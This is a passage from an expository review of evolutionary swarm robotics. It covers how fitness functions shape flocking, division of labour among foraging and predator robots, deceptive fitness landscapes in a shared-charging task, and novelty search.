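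Trianni and López-Ibáñez describe these clusters as local optima, solutions that small changes make worse even though better solutions exist further away. Their measure of motion suggests how the robots got stuck. If ten robots drive off in ten directions, the centre of the group hardly moves, so they lose cohesion and gain almost nothing. Moving helps only once they head in the same direction. Baldassarre and colleagues' robots had an advantage because each could steer by the light without help from the others.

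A similar trap can exist in their task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group first attempting to move scores 0.6 for compactness and 0.6 for speed. At W = 0.75 its total is 0.60, against 0.80 for the still cluster. Selection would discard this group long before its descendants could become a flock that scores 0.825, so the fitness function would be deceptive.

Multiplying the objectives removes some of these traps. In the invented example, the product is 0.45 for the still cluster and 0.72 for the flock, and there is no weight to choose. Reynolds also multiplies, but first raises the lowest possible score on each objective from 0 to 0.01, so that a complete failure on one does not hide progress on the others. But a product penalises standing still only if one of its factors does. When Reynolds left the birds' speed out of the score, the search kept running into an "annoyingly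 large" region of solutions in which the birds hardly moved, since a bird that stays put can keep a proper distance from its neighbours and never hit an obstacle. He therefore added a target speed of 19 to 21 metres per second.

The outcome varies even when the formula rewards the right behaviour. Reynolds repeated one search 38 times, changing only the random numbers. The best score at the end of a run was typically about 0.83 but could be as low as 0.76. Doubling the length of the search raised the result from around 0.82 to around 0.88, so higher scores were possible than the shorter runs had reached.

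### Keeping the objectives apart

Designers can also keep the objectives separate until the search is over. Trianni and López-Ibáñez scored motion and cohesion separately and let evolution build up a set of groups in which none was beaten by another on both measures. Loose groups could survive if they moved far, and slow ones if they stayed compact, which gave the search more than one way to reach a good flock. Every run produced groups with reasonably good motion and cohesion, which the weighted sums did not achieve.

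The designer still has to choose a group from the set. Some are useless, such as groups that cluster tightly and never move, or that split up and leave in several directions. But choosing is easier than setting a weight in advance, because the designer can see how each compromise behaves. Trianni and López-Ibáñez add that a single score works better when a good one is already known, since the search can then concentrate on it. They think this is rare in evolutionary robotics, and that much of the published work leaves out a laborious search for the right fitness function.

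Later work with e-puck robots, small wheeled machines common in research, supports keeping the objectives separate. Garzón Ramos, Pagnozzi and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic design of robot swarms under concurrent design criteria*, compared several ways of designing controllers for swarms that perform two missions in sequence. Some methods merged the two mission scores by a weighted sum, a product or a measure of distance, while one kept them separate. The best results, in realistic simulations and in demonstrations with physical robots, came from assembling controllers from ready-made modules and from keeping the scores separate.

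## Flocks that broke apart while scoring well

In the light-seeking experiment, flocking was one of several ways to do another task. Researchers who want flocking for its own sake need a formula that gives a high score to a flock and a low score to any other behaviour. In the best-documented attempt, the formula rewarded robots for staying close to their neighbours and heading the same way. The robots learned to do both, but the swarm split up in almost half the trials.

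### Early attempts with simulated fish

In *(Not) Evolving Collective Behaviours in Synthetic Fish*, Zaera, Cliff and Bruten (1996) tried to evolve neural networks that would make simulated fish swim as a school. The fish moved in three dimensions with realistic inertia and drag. The behaviours rewarded included matching neighbours' speed and keeping a certain distance from neighbours. Some of the evolved fish gathered and others spread out, but none schooled.

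They blamed the fitness function. They thought schooling arises from many interacting factors that a simple formula cannot capture, and they knew of no work on collective behaviour that measured it as a single number. According to Brooks (2005), a student essay on evolving flocks, they thought an adequate function would have to combine several objectives, and that without one a person would have to monitor the evolution.

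This diagnosis is hard to check. Ramos, Oliveira and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evolving flocking in embodied agents* that Zaera and colleagues did not specify the fitness functions they had tried or analyse the resulting behaviour quantitatively. So nobody can score an ideal school under those functions to find out whether the functions or the search was at fault.

The search in the fish experiment was limited to 100 generations and very small networks, as Felt and Koonce (2012) note in *Evolving Flocking Navigation Controllers for Adaptive Swarms*, a student project modelled on that experiment. They simulated ten agents in two dimensions with almost no physics, gave each one exact information about its nearest neighbours, and ran most experiments for 1,000 generations, but they failed too. When they rewarded the agents only for their distances from one another, the group collapsed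 into a tight mass. After they added a penalty for crowding, the agents formed a well-spaced cluster that moved slowly as a group, but drifted further and further apart in longer simulations. Felt and Koonce came to agree with Zaera and colleagues that a good fitness function for flocking is at least as hard to write as a flocking program.

Ward, Gobet and Kendall (2001), in *Evolving Collective Behavior in an Artificial Ecology*, avoided the problem by not scoring schooling. They put simulated prey and predators in a world with clumps of food and gave each creature a store of energy. In their main experiment, every move used up one unit and every collision three. Prey gained 20 units by eating food. When a predator bit them, they lost 15 units and the predator gained 25. Selection favoured pairs that had mated while their energy was high. Ward and colleagues expected the danger from predators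 to drive the prey into schools.

Over ten runs of 25 generations, the prey were on average 122 units apart, compared with 152 at their random starting positions. Ward and colleagues concluded that the prey had learned to school and that predators were key. Their measurements support both claims only weakly. Without predators, the prey were 131 units apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. The prey also moved much closer to the food, and animals that converge on the same clump end up close together even if they ignore each other. Distance also doesn't show whether they swim in the same direction. Ramos and colleagues add that the published pictures show several groups of prey splitting up rather than a single school.

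### Three rules turned into a fitness function

Ramos and colleagues returned to an explicit score and based it on the best-known model of flocking. In 1987 Reynolds had published "boids", a computer model in which each simulated bird reacts only to the birds near it, according to three rules:

- Cohesion: steer towards the centre of the nearby birds.
- Separation: steer away from birds that are too close.
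- Alignment: match the average heading of the nearby birds.

The model produces convincing flocks, although none of its rules describes a flock. *Declarative vs Rule-based Control for Flocking Dynamics* (2017) contrasts these rules with an objective, since the formation results from the birds' interactions and is not a stated goal. Ramos and colleagues wanted to know whether the same three rules would also work as an objective.

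The simulated robots were 10 centimetres across and drove at up to 10 centimetres per second on an unbounded floor. Each robot could sense others only within 25 centimetres. Four sensors measured the distance to the nearest robot in each quarter of its surroundings, and a fifth compared the robot's heading with the average heading of its neighbours. All the robots in a group had the same neural network. Each trial lasted 300 seconds and began with the robots close together, at random positions and facing in random directions.

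The score for a trial was

F = (1/T) · Σ (C + S + A) + M,

where the sum runs over the T time steps of the trial. C, S and A are the terms for cohesion, separation and alignment. M rewards travel and equals the average distance the robots moved from their starting positions, divided by 5 metres and capped at 1. The highest possible total is 3.

To measure alignment, Ramos and colleagues represented each robot's heading as an arrow of length 1, averaged the arrows and took the length of the result. This length is 1 if all the robots face the same way and 0 if their headings cancel out. They tried two versions of the function, which average the arrows of different sets of robots and measure cohesion differently.

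| Term | Local version | Whole-swarm version |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | (1/N) · Σ (1 − d/R), where d is a robot's distance from its neighbours and R is the 25-centimetre sensor range | 1/G, where G is the number of separate groups |
| Alignment | Length of the average arrow of a robot and its neighbours, averaged over all N robots | Length of the average arrow of all N robots |
| Separation | Minus the share of robots in a collision | The same |

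In the whole-swarm version, two robots belong to the same group if they are within 25 centimetres of each other or are connected by a chain of robots with gaps no larger than that. A long, thin flock therefore counts as one group, even though the robots at its ends cannot sense each other.

### Two flocks with the score of one

Ramos and colleagues ran evolution 30 times with the local version, for 6,000 generations each. They scored every controller in 24 trials, six for each group size of 5, 8, 11 and 16 robots. They then tested the best controller from each run in 400 new trials.

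The highest-scoring controller averaged 2.70 out of 3, but its robots ended trials in 1.42 groups on average, which means the swarm split in two in almost half the trials. The robots had learned to flock with their immediate neighbours but not with the whole swarm.

An invented example shows why the score did not prevent flocks from breaking apart. Suppose 16 robots have all travelled at least 5 metres without colliding, and their spacing gives a local cohesion of 0.7. Both versions of the function can then score the same arrangements by adding cohesion, alignment and travel, in that order.

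| Arrangement | Local score | Whole-swarm score |
|---|---|---|
| One flock of 16 | 0.7 + 1 + 1 = 2.7 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Two clusters of 8, moving in opposite directions | 0.7 + 1 + 1 = 2.7 | 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5 |
| Clusters of 12 and 4, moving in opposite directions | 0.7 + 1 + 1 = 2.7 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 |
| Two clusters of 8, moving in the same direction but out of range | 0.7 + 1 + 1 = 2.7 | 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 |

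When two clusters of eight move in opposite directions, every robot has the same heading as its neighbours, so local alignment is perfect. Alignment over the whole swarm is zero because the opposite headings cancel. The travel reward, M, does not penalize the split, because it measures how far each robot has gone regardless of direction. When the clusters move in the same direction, whole-swarm alignment is also perfect, and only the number of groups shows the split.

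This formula gives a single flock, the intended behaviour, the same score as a split swarm, so neither an objective that favours splitting nor a failed search explains the result. Selection does nothing to prevent splits, and a longer search or more runs would not change that. Keeping 16 robots together is probably harder than keeping eight together, so a search that scores both results equally will tend to end with the easier one. The local score does penalise a robot that leaves alone, because a robot without neighbours earns nothing for alignment, but two robots that leave together avoid this penalty.

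Changing the weights did not help either. Ramos and colleagues multiplied the cohesion term by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 while leaving alignment at full weight, and then did the reverse. The swarm quickly broke up every time. The weight on compactness had made a large difference for the robots approaching a light, but in that task compactness was a property of the whole group. Here one flock and two flocks score the same on every term, so they tie under any weights.

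The splits were usually milder than two halves driving apart. On average, the largest group contained 89 per cent of the robots, and alignment over the whole swarm was still 0.90. Alignment would have been far lower if half the swarm had regularly gone the opposite way.

### Scoring the whole swarm

Ramos and colleagues then repeated the 30 runs twice, once with the whole-swarm version and once with a version that did not reward alignment. The table gives the results for the highest-scoring controller under each formula.

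| | Local | Whole swarm | Whole swarm, no reward for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.70 out of 3 | 2.87 out of 3 | 1.95 out of 2 |
| Groups | 1.42 | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| Robots in the largest group | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| Alignment over the whole swarm | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The scores come from different formulas, so comparing them directly is of little use. The other rows use the same measures throughout, and the controllers that evolved under whole-swarm scoring did better on all of them. The robots' sensors, networks and amount of computation had not changed. Robots still could not sense anything beyond 25 centimetres, so short-range sensing alone cannot explain why the local swarms split so often.

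With 400 trials for each controller, the difference between 1.42 and 1.19 groups is too large to be chance. But it is a difference between two controllers, each the best of its 30 runs, and Ramos and colleagues did not report how often the other controllers' swarms split. The smaller difference between 1.19 and 1.10 may depend on which controllers happened to score best, so it is not good evidence that rewarding alignment does harm.

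The last column does show that the reward for alignment was unnecessary. Ramos and colleagues explain that robots stay within range of their neighbours by turning when they turn, so a swarm that has to travel as one group does best by heading the same way. Reynolds also got alignment without rewarding it, but his simulated birds had a built-in tendency to align, and evolution only set its strength. The robots' networks received their neighbours' headings as input but had no built-in rule for using them, so their result is stronger evidence.

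Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Brambati, Celani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together*, let simulated agents learn how much to steer towards their neighbours and how much to copy their headings. When the experimenters penalised only large distances between agents, the agents mostly steered towards each other and formed a compact swarm with no common direction. When they also penalised crowding, agents that were close to their neighbours learned to copy their headings, and the group became a flock. The ability to align was built in, as in Reynolds's model, but the agents had to learn when to use it.

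### Flocking on the spot and circling before departure

Ramos and colleagues added the reward for travel later. Their initial experiments used only the terms for the three rules, and the robots flocked around their starting positions. This satisfied the formula completely, because the three rules require robots to move as a flock but not to go anywhere. The experimenters called the travel term optional and suggested replacing it with one for a particular job, such as covering an area.

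Under whole-swarm scoring, the robots also developed a behaviour that no term in the score described. For about the first 30 seconds, they drove in small circles around their starting positions. These positions were random, so some robots began out of range of all the others, and circling brought them into contact. Once the robots had found each other and lined up, they left as one flock.

The thirty-second delay was worthwhile. One robot left behind for the whole trial would have raised the number of groups from one to two and lowered the swarm's cohesion score by 0.5 points. Going without alignment for thirty seconds, a tenth of the trial, lost the swarm at most 0.1 points. The swarm still had time to earn the reward for travel, because a robot at top speed covers 5 metres in 50 seconds. The three robots that travelled in a line had found one another in the same way.

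The circling appeared again when Ramos and colleagues evolved controllers for groups of up to 40 robots in trials twice as long. They had enough computing time for only three such runs and call the results preliminary. All of this work was in simulation, with robots that had no inertia and could change speed and direction almost instantly, so it is unclear how well the controllers would work on real robots.

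### Rules to follow and rules to score by

Rules that produce a behaviour when robots follow them may not fully specify that behaviour when a designer uses them as a score. Reynolds's rules determine how each boid moves from its current position, but whether the boids form one flock also depends on how many there are, where they start and how far they can see. A score based on the same rules measures only how well each robot conforms to them, so robots that have split into two flocks can score as well as robots in one.

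Even when agents follow the rules, they form a single flock only under favourable conditions. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) describes Olfati-Saber's 2006 analysis of a mathematical version of all three rules. With more than about 100 agents and no special starting arrangement, the agents formed several groups that moved in different directions. Adding a navigation term to each agent's control solved the problem. Part of the trouble in the robot experiment therefore came from the rules themselves, under which agents ignore any others that are out of range.

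Local scores do not always fail, and much depends on which robots count as neighbours. Brambati and colleagues scored each agent only on d, its average distance from its neighbours, with the cost

L(d) = 1/d − 2/√d,

which is lowest at d = 1 and rises if the neighbours are nearer or further away. Groups of 100 agents stayed together with an alignment of about 0.95, although no term measured the whole group. The likely reason is that Brambati and colleagues set no distance limit on neighbours. They divided the plane into territories, each containing the points closest to one agent, and counted two agents as neighbours if their territories touched. If such a group splits, agents on the facing edges still have neighbours in the other half, and their cost rises as the gap widens. In the robot experiment, a robot more than 25 centimetres away simply dropped out of the calculation.

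This approach became less reliable in large groups when the agents learned separately. With 1,600 agents that pooled what they learned, alignment was about 0.94. When each agent learned only from its own experience, alignment fell to about 0.84 and the flock partly lost its cohesion. According to Brambati and colleagues, this happened because a single agent in a large group has difficulty experiencing the full range of distances during training.

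Designers still have practical reasons to score locally. Ramos and colleagues calculated their scores after each trial from the simulator's record of every robot's position. Robots that learn from their own observations have no such record. A robot that receives information only from its immediate neighbours cannot calculate a reward that depends on the whole flock, so *Learning Efficient Flocking Control based on Gibbs Random Fields* (2025) breaks that reward into local ones. *Multi-Task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Skill Graphs* (2025) also turns Reynolds's three rules into three rewards based on a robot's neighbours.

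*Sensor to Pixels* (2026) combines local and shared rewards for a swarm that has to gather in one place. Each agent earns a local reward for keeping sight of the neighbours it has already found. All agents also share a reward based on how much the circle enclosing them has shrunk since the previous step. Two clusters moving apart could each earn the full local reward, but the circle around them would grow and the shared reward would be negative.

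## Division of labour in foraging robots and predator teams

The robots in a flock all do the same job, but robots that fetch items or hunt can divide the work. Several evolved groups have done so even though they were scored only on the final result. Some feature of the robots' surroundings made dividing the work advantageous, and in some cases the designers had chosen that feature for this purpose.

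### Robots modelled on leafcutter ants

Some leafcutter ants divide the work of harvesting a tree. "Droppers" cut pieces of leaf and let them fall, and "collectors" carry the fallen pieces to the nest. In species that harvest grass, each ant usually carries its own piece home. In *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015) gave simulated robots a similar task to find out whether this division of labour could evolve.

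The robots fetched items from a source area at the top of an 8-degree slope and delivered them to a nest at the bottom. An item released on the slope slid down and stopped in a "cache" just before the nest. A robot could drop items from the top, collect them from the cache, or act as a generalist and carry each item all the way. The simulator replaced each item that a robot picked up from the source, so the source always held five. Ferrante and colleagues also ran the task in a flat arena of the same size.

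The fitness of a group was the number of items it brought to the nest in 5,000 simulated seconds.

The controllers were lists of rules, not neural networks. Each rule gave conditions, such as being at the source without an item, and actions to take with a certain probability when those conditions held. The method, called grammatical evolution, mutates and recombines the instructions for writing such rules. The robots started with only three ways of moving: towards a light beyond the source, away from it, or at random. They could pick up and drop items, and they could sense which area they were in and whether they were carrying anything. A built-in routine kept them from colliding. Ferrante and colleagues ran evolution 22 times for 2,000 generations each, using groups of four robots with identical controllers. The runs took three months on a computer cluster.

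### How often and how strongly the robots specialised

In 13 of the 22 runs, most items were handled by more than one robot on their way to the nest. In the eight runs that delivered more than about 100 items, an average of 92 per cent of items were handled this way. In the flat arena, no controller evolved to divide the work.

The figure of 13 probably overstates the success. Two groups shared the handling of items only because they kept dropping them and picking them up all over the arena, which did little to increase deliveries. Some other groups divided the work but moved badly. The eight best runs, 36 per cent of the total, are a better estimate of how often evolution produced an effective division of labour. Rewarding specialisation directly would have been risky, because a fitness function that gave points for items that several robots had handled would have given the two wasteful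 groups high scores.

In one run that Ferrante and colleagues describe, the robots were foraging as generalists by generation 500 and had begun to divide the work by generation 1,000. No run returned to generalist foraging after reaching a high degree of division. Some runs stayed with generalist foraging, which is a local optimum in the sloped environment.

The robots had no fixed roles. In the controller that Ferrante and colleagues examine most closely, all four robots first climbed to the source, but within 500 to 1,000 seconds the group had settled into two droppers and two collectors. Robots at the top moved down to the cache at random, with a probability set by their rules. A robot heading back up from the nest took any item it found at the cache and continued up the slope only if there was none. Robots therefore stayed at the bottom when the cache was full and went up to drop more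 items when it was empty. Biologists call this stigmergy, where individuals coordinate through the changes they make to their surroundings.

The same rules worked in groups of 20 robots in a proportionally larger arena. With five times as many robots, the eight best controllers delivered 4.4 times as many items on average.

### What made dividing the work pay

The speeds in the simulator explain most of the advantage.

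| Crossing one metre | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Robot climbing the slope | 67 |
| Robot on flat ground | 6.7 |
| Robot descending the slope | 4.3 |
| Item sliding down the slope | 1 |

The slide saves time mainly by sparing droppers repeated climbs. A generalist has to climb the slope again for every item it fetches from the source, while a dropper climbs once and stays, because no robot has to go down with the item. Items also reach the cache sooner by sliding than when a robot carries them, but this saves only about 3 seconds per metre.

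Items on flat ground do not move by themselves, so two robots that relay an item across the arena must together carry it the whole distance and travel the same distance back. The second robot also spends time finding the item. Each arena's score counted deliveries, so the difference in strategy came from the ground.

Splitting a delivery can also help on level ground if robots get in each other's way. In *Evolutionary-Based Control Approaches for Multirobot Systems*, Thangavelautham, Barfoot and D'Eleuterio evolved teams of rovers to gather material and dump it in a marked area. They scored each team on the amount that ended up there. The rovers evolved to pass material from one to another like a bucket brigade, which reduced travel and left fewer robots to avoid in the dumping area. Controllers evolved with a single robot never learned to hand material over or avoid other robots, and performance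 fell when four or more robots used them. The researchers wanted evolution to break the task down by itself, and they list the bucket brigade among the novel behaviours that a human designer might have overlooked.

### Ready-made behaviours and simpler ones

Ferrante and colleagues also looked for the best division of labour among robots that could already do each job. They wrote dropper, collector and generalist programs by hand, gave each robot one program for the whole trial, and tested all 15 ways of distributing the programs among four robots. Two droppers and two collectors did best on the slope, with an average of 144 items, while four generalists did best on flat ground, with 120. A search starting from any other mix could reach the best one through a series of improvements, without getting stuck at a local optimum.

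The best controller that evolved from simple movements delivered 135 items on the slope, close to the 144 delivered by the best hand-written team, even though it was given no information about how to split the job. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. But 14 of the 22 runs delivered fewer than about 100 items. Ferrante and colleagues conclude that division of labour evolves more easily when behaviours for the separate jobs already exist. They suggest that insects took this route, for example when care for siblings developed from parental care. Their conclusion is plausible, but the comparison leaves out the effort of producing the ready-made behaviours, which the experimenters supplied.

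Ferrante and colleagues hoped for division of labour and tested for it, choosing an arena with a slope because they predicted that a slope would favour it. They were less sure that it could evolve from simple movements, which they say no earlier study had achieved. They call it surprising that it did, and that robots with identical controllers specialised. The experiment also left open how the robots would share out the jobs. The rules allowed for a mechanism well known from ant research, in which an individual takes up a job once the need for it passes a threshold, but it did not evolve in any of the controllers.

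### What specialists cost to evolve

In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) took into account the effort needed to produce specialists. They evolved separate neural networks for a dropper, a collector and a generalist, each for 100 generations with one robot in the arena, and then tested the robots in pairs. Two generalists outperformed every pair of a dropper and a collector. A pair of specialists can deliver no more than its weaker member allows, and it has to find and grasp every object twice. The evidence is thin, with three runs for each behaviour and ten trials for each pair, and the generalists had twice as much simulated time to evolve as the two specialists together.

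In a follow-up, *The Evaluation Cost of Task Specialization in Evolutionary Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) used a faster simulator and varied the size of the team and the length of the search. The generalists got the whole budget of generations, while droppers and collectors got half each. The specialists overtook the generalists at every team size, and much sooner in large teams.

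| Robots in the team | Generations up to which generalists did at least as well |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 300 |
| 6 | 100 |
| 8 | 30 |

With two and six robots, the specialists' later lead was not always statistically significant. The table fits the earlier result, in which two generalists beat two specialists after a short search.

In both studies, the experimenters had split the job themselves and scored droppers and collectors separately. They scored generalists only on objects delivered, yet in three of the five runs with teams of eight, the generalists evolved to divide the work. Each robot kept to one part of the arena and avoided crossing the slope. Robots that started near the source acted as droppers, and those that started near the cache or the target area acted as collectors. Leopardi and colleagues knew about Ferrante and colleagues' experiment but had expected generalist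 behaviour from these runs, so this division of labour was more of a surprise than the one in the earlier experiment. Other generalists evolved a traffic rule that the experimenters hadn't specified, driving uphill on one side of the arena and downhill on the other.

Robots climbed this slope at a fifth of their normal speed, so staying off it saved time. Leopardi and colleagues do not explain why only teams of eight divided the work, but the random starting positions may have mattered. If robots never cross the slope, a team with everyone at one end will soon stop delivering anything, which makes refusing to cross a bad strategy for a small team but a fairly safe one for a large team. If each robot is equally likely to end up at the top or the bottom, all of them are at the same end in half the trials with two robots, one in eight with four, and fewer than one in a hundred with eight.

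These controllers also cast doubt on an earlier opinion from Ferrante and colleagues that a neural network would need some memory and a way to switch between behaviours at random before identical robots could specialise. Leopardi and colleagues' networks had neither, but their robots still specialised because each robot's starting position determined its job. Such a team is probably worse at adjusting the number of droppers when the cache runs empty.

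### Two chasers and a blocker

Robots with different controllers can take up different roles wherever they are. In *Coevolution of Role-Based Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, Yong and Miikkulainen (2009) evolved teams of three simulated predators, each with its own neural network, to catch one prey.

The predators and the prey moved on a grid of 100 by 100 squares with joined edges, so an animal that left at the top reappeared at the bottom. The prey was as fast as the predators and always ran directly away from the nearest one. The predators started side by side in a corner and had 150 moves for one of them to land on the prey. They could not succeed if they only chased it, because without walls the prey could keep its distance forever.

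All three predators shared one score. If they caught the prey, the score depended on how close the whole team was to it at the end. If they failed, it depended on how much closer to the prey they had come since the start. The time they took and their individual actions did not count.

Yong and Miikkulainen evolved a separate population of 100 candidates for every neuron in every predator's network. The algorithm picked candidates at random, assembled them into three networks, tested the team and credited its score to every neuron that had taken part. The prey stood still in the first of six stages and became harder to catch in each later one. When evolution started with the prey from the final stage, the predators rarely got close enough to discover how to catch it.

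In the teams whose members could not sense one another, each predator evolved a fixed role. In a typical hunt, two predators first moved east and the third moved west, until the prey was directly north of them. The two then chased it north, while the third acted as a blocker, moving only sideways and staying in the prey's column. Because opposite edges of the grid joined, the prey ran north into the blocker. Each predator reacted to the prey, whose movements depended on all three predators. Yong and Miikkulainen classify this as stigmergy too.

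The roles helped because the prey could escape any attack from one side. Three predators that had evolved alone all chased it in the same direction when put together, and they never caught it. Teams with identical controllers solved the task in only 3 of 100 runs, even though their members received one another's positions. According to Yong and Miikkulainen, identical predators that start side by side all make the same first moves and have trouble separating. The three identical robots that travelled in a line did not have this problem because they started at random positions, facing in random directions.

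### Hunting with and without communication

Yong and Miikkulainen compared three kinds of team, with ten runs for each. In the first, the predators had separate networks and no information about one another. In the second, each predator also received the positions of the other two, as if its teammates were broadcasting them. In the third, a single central network controlled all three predators.

The teams without communication evolved a reliable solution more than twice as fast as those with it. The central controller took about 50 per cent more generations than the communicating teams. Communicating predators needed larger networks, but network size does not explain the differences. The order stayed the same when Yong and Miikkulainen made every network the same size and filled the unused inputs with random noise.

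In the communicating teams, 91 per cent of a predator's actions depended on where its team mates were. These predators switched between several strategies, so each had to learn to act well in many more situations. A predator that did not receive its team mates' positions could specialise in one role.

Another test suggests that receiving team mates' positions did little harm in itself. Yong and Miikkulainen started evolution with the connections that carried those positions set to zero. The communicating teams then evolved about three times as fast as before, and as fast as the teams without communication. Only 14 per cent of their actions depended on team mates. When the connections started with random strengths, it was easier to evolve a use for them than to turn them all off.

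Yong and Miikkulainen were partly looking for division of labour. They predicted that separate networks would beat a central one, and that coordination through the prey would beat communication. In explaining their score, they also wrote that any successful team would have to trap the prey between predators. They were surprised by how well the fixed roles of the teams without communication worked against unfamiliar prey behaviour, because the communicating teams had seemed more flexible. When the prey moved three times as fast as usual and sometimes in a random direction, the teams without communication still caught it about half the time, significantly more often than the communicating teams. Neither kind of team coped with a prey that always ran to the right.

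The advantage of silence depends on the task. In other versions of the hunt, the predators have to occupy particular squares around the prey at the same moment. Yong and Miikkulainen think this would require communication, because no predator could guess exactly where the others were.

### Swarms that climb a gradient

Van Diggelen, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Environment induced emergence of collective behaviour in evolving swarms with limited sensing*, gave 14 simulated robots a task that seemed to require cooperation but did not reward them for cooperating. The robots were on a square floor that grew brighter towards the centre. Each robot could measure the light only at its own position and had no memory, so it could not tell in which direction the light increased. It could also sense the distance and heading of the nearest robot in each of four directions, up to 2 metres away. The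 score was the average brightness at the robots' positions over ten minutes, divided by the maximum brightness.

All the robots had the same controller, and no specialised subgroups evolved. The swarm alternated between periods when the robots headed in different directions and periods when they lined up and travelled together, mostly towards the light. The average brightness rose when they were aligned and levelled off or fell when they were not. Moving together probably helped because robots a few metres apart measure the light in several places at once. One of Van Diggelen and colleagues' research questions was whether collective behaviour would appear, and they wrote that they hoped to see it.

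They then took the best controllers, which had evolved in swarms of 14, and tested them in swarms of 5 and 50. Average scores were similar at all three sizes and highest at 14. The swarms of 50 varied least from trial to trial, perhaps because they covered more ground.

Specialised subgroups appeared in a later experiment designed to produce them. In *Emergence of specialized Collective Behaviors in Evolving Heterogeneous Swarms*, van Diggelen, De Carlo and colleagues (2024) gave ten robots one neural network and ten robots another. They evolved both networks together under the same brightness score for the whole swarm, and left it to evolution how the two halves would differ.

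In the best of ten runs, half of the robots evolved to move in close alignment. The other half moved more loosely and crowded into the brightest area, while the aligned robots circled the centre at a distance. To see what each kind contributed, van Diggelen and colleagues tested swarms of 20 robots with different proportions of the two kinds and from different starting points.

| Distance from the centre at the start | All loose | Half and half | All aligned |
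|---|---|---|---|
| 0 metres | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 6 metres | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 9 metres | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 12 metres | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Swarms with both kinds of robot did best when they started far from the centre, where the light was faint. When swarms started at the centre, they had nothing to search for, and robots that packed closely together scored highest.

The mixed swarm scored higher in larger groups, with 0.35 for 10 robots, 0.39 for 20 and 0.47 for 50. Van Diggelen and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that let robots switch between the two networks. Every five seconds, each robot chose a network at random, with a higher chance of the loose one in brighter light. This raised the scores to 0.40, 0.43 and 0.49, a statistically significant improvement at every group size.

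These results show that the two kinds of robot complemented each other, but not that a swarm needs both. The swarms of a single kind used networks that had evolved alongside the other kind, so they had never had to do the whole task alone. A fair comparison would require a swarm with one controller that evolved under the same conditions. The closest is the 2022 experiment with identical robots. In an arena of the same size, the best controllers from its runs averaged 0.39 on the same formula, about the same as the mixed swarm of 20. The two experiments differed in the number of robots and the method of evolution, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it gives no sign that specialisation made the swarm better at finding the light.

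## Swarms that stopped at poor strategies, and search without a goal

Evolution can stop at a poor strategy even when the fitness function scores the right one highest, as in the runs that never found the best-scoring way to flock toward a light. Gomes and colleagues studied this problem in simulated robots that had to share one charging station. To address it, they used novelty search, which selects controllers for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of how well they do the task. Other researchers have since used novelty search with no task at all, to find out what very simple robots can do together.

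### A trap at the charging station

A fitness function is deceptive when its rewards for early improvement lead the search away from the best solutions. The charging task shows how this happens. Five identical robots shared an arena three metres square, with a central charging station that had room for one robot. Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy and used 5 units a second standing still or 10 at full speed. A robot that stopped inside the station gained 100 units a second. Trials lasted 250 seconds, but a robot that never charged ran out of energy within 200 seconds.

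The score was

F = 0.9 · (survivors / N) + 0.1 · E,

where N is the number of robots and E is their average energy over the whole trial, as a fraction of a full charge. The formula and the energy figures give approximate scores for four ways of behaving. The last is the practical maximum that Gomes and colleagues report.

| Behaviour | Survivors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All drive at full speed and never charge | 0 | 0.02 |
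| All stand still | 0 | 0.04 |
| One robot keeps the station and the rest run out | 1 | 0.22 |
| All five share the station | 5 | 0.98 |

Standing still scores twice as much as driving around, but a robot has to drive around to find the charging station, which it can sense only from within a metre. Selection therefore favours ever slower robots, which are less likely to find the station. To reverse this trend, a controller has to lose some of its energy score before it gains anything from charging.

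Robots that find the station face a second trap. To share it, a robot must leave when another arrives and return before its own energy runs out. A robot that has evolved only to leave doesn't help the group, because the newcomer survives in its place. If the newcomer leaves too, both may run out of energy, and the score drops to that of a swarm that never charged.

The energy term was included to help evolution get started. Only about 1 per cent of random controllers kept even one robot alive to the end in any of ten trials, so if the score had measured survival alone, selection would have had almost no differences to act on at first. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. The energy term carried a tenth of the weight, but when no robot survived, the score depended entirely on this term, which rewarded saving energy.

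Gomes and colleagues ran goal-directed evolution 30 times for 400 generations. Ten runs came close to the maximum score, ten never produced a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive, and ten ended in between. In the low-scoring runs, either all the robots stayed almost still until they ran out of energy, or they moved slowly in small circles until one found the station and occupied it permanently.

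Gomes and Christensen (2013), in *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, repeated the task with three robots and found the same two traps, with scores of about 0.04 and 0.38. They combined each controller's ten trials by the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lowest values. A controller that scored 0.38 in five trials and 0.04 in the other five would get 0.07 overall, compared with 0.21 under an ordinary average. Finding the station half the time would therefore barely have raised the score, which probably made the first trap harder to leave. In almost all the goal-directed runs, the robots still did not move after 50 generations.

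Since sharing scored far above everything else, the search was at fault here and not the objective.

### How novelty search works

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search for problems like this one. It keeps the usual cycle of testing, selection and mutation, and changes only the score:

1. Run each controller and describe what the swarm did as a list of numbers.
2. Compare the list with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours.
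3. Give the highest scores to the controllers whose lists differ most from their nearest neighbours, and breed from them.
4. Add some of the new behaviours to the archive, so that the search does not keep rewarding what it has already found.

The novelty of a behaviour x is its mean distance from the k most similar behaviours seen so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour and dist is usually the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Gomes and colleagues set k to 15 and archived each behaviour with a probability of 2 per cent.

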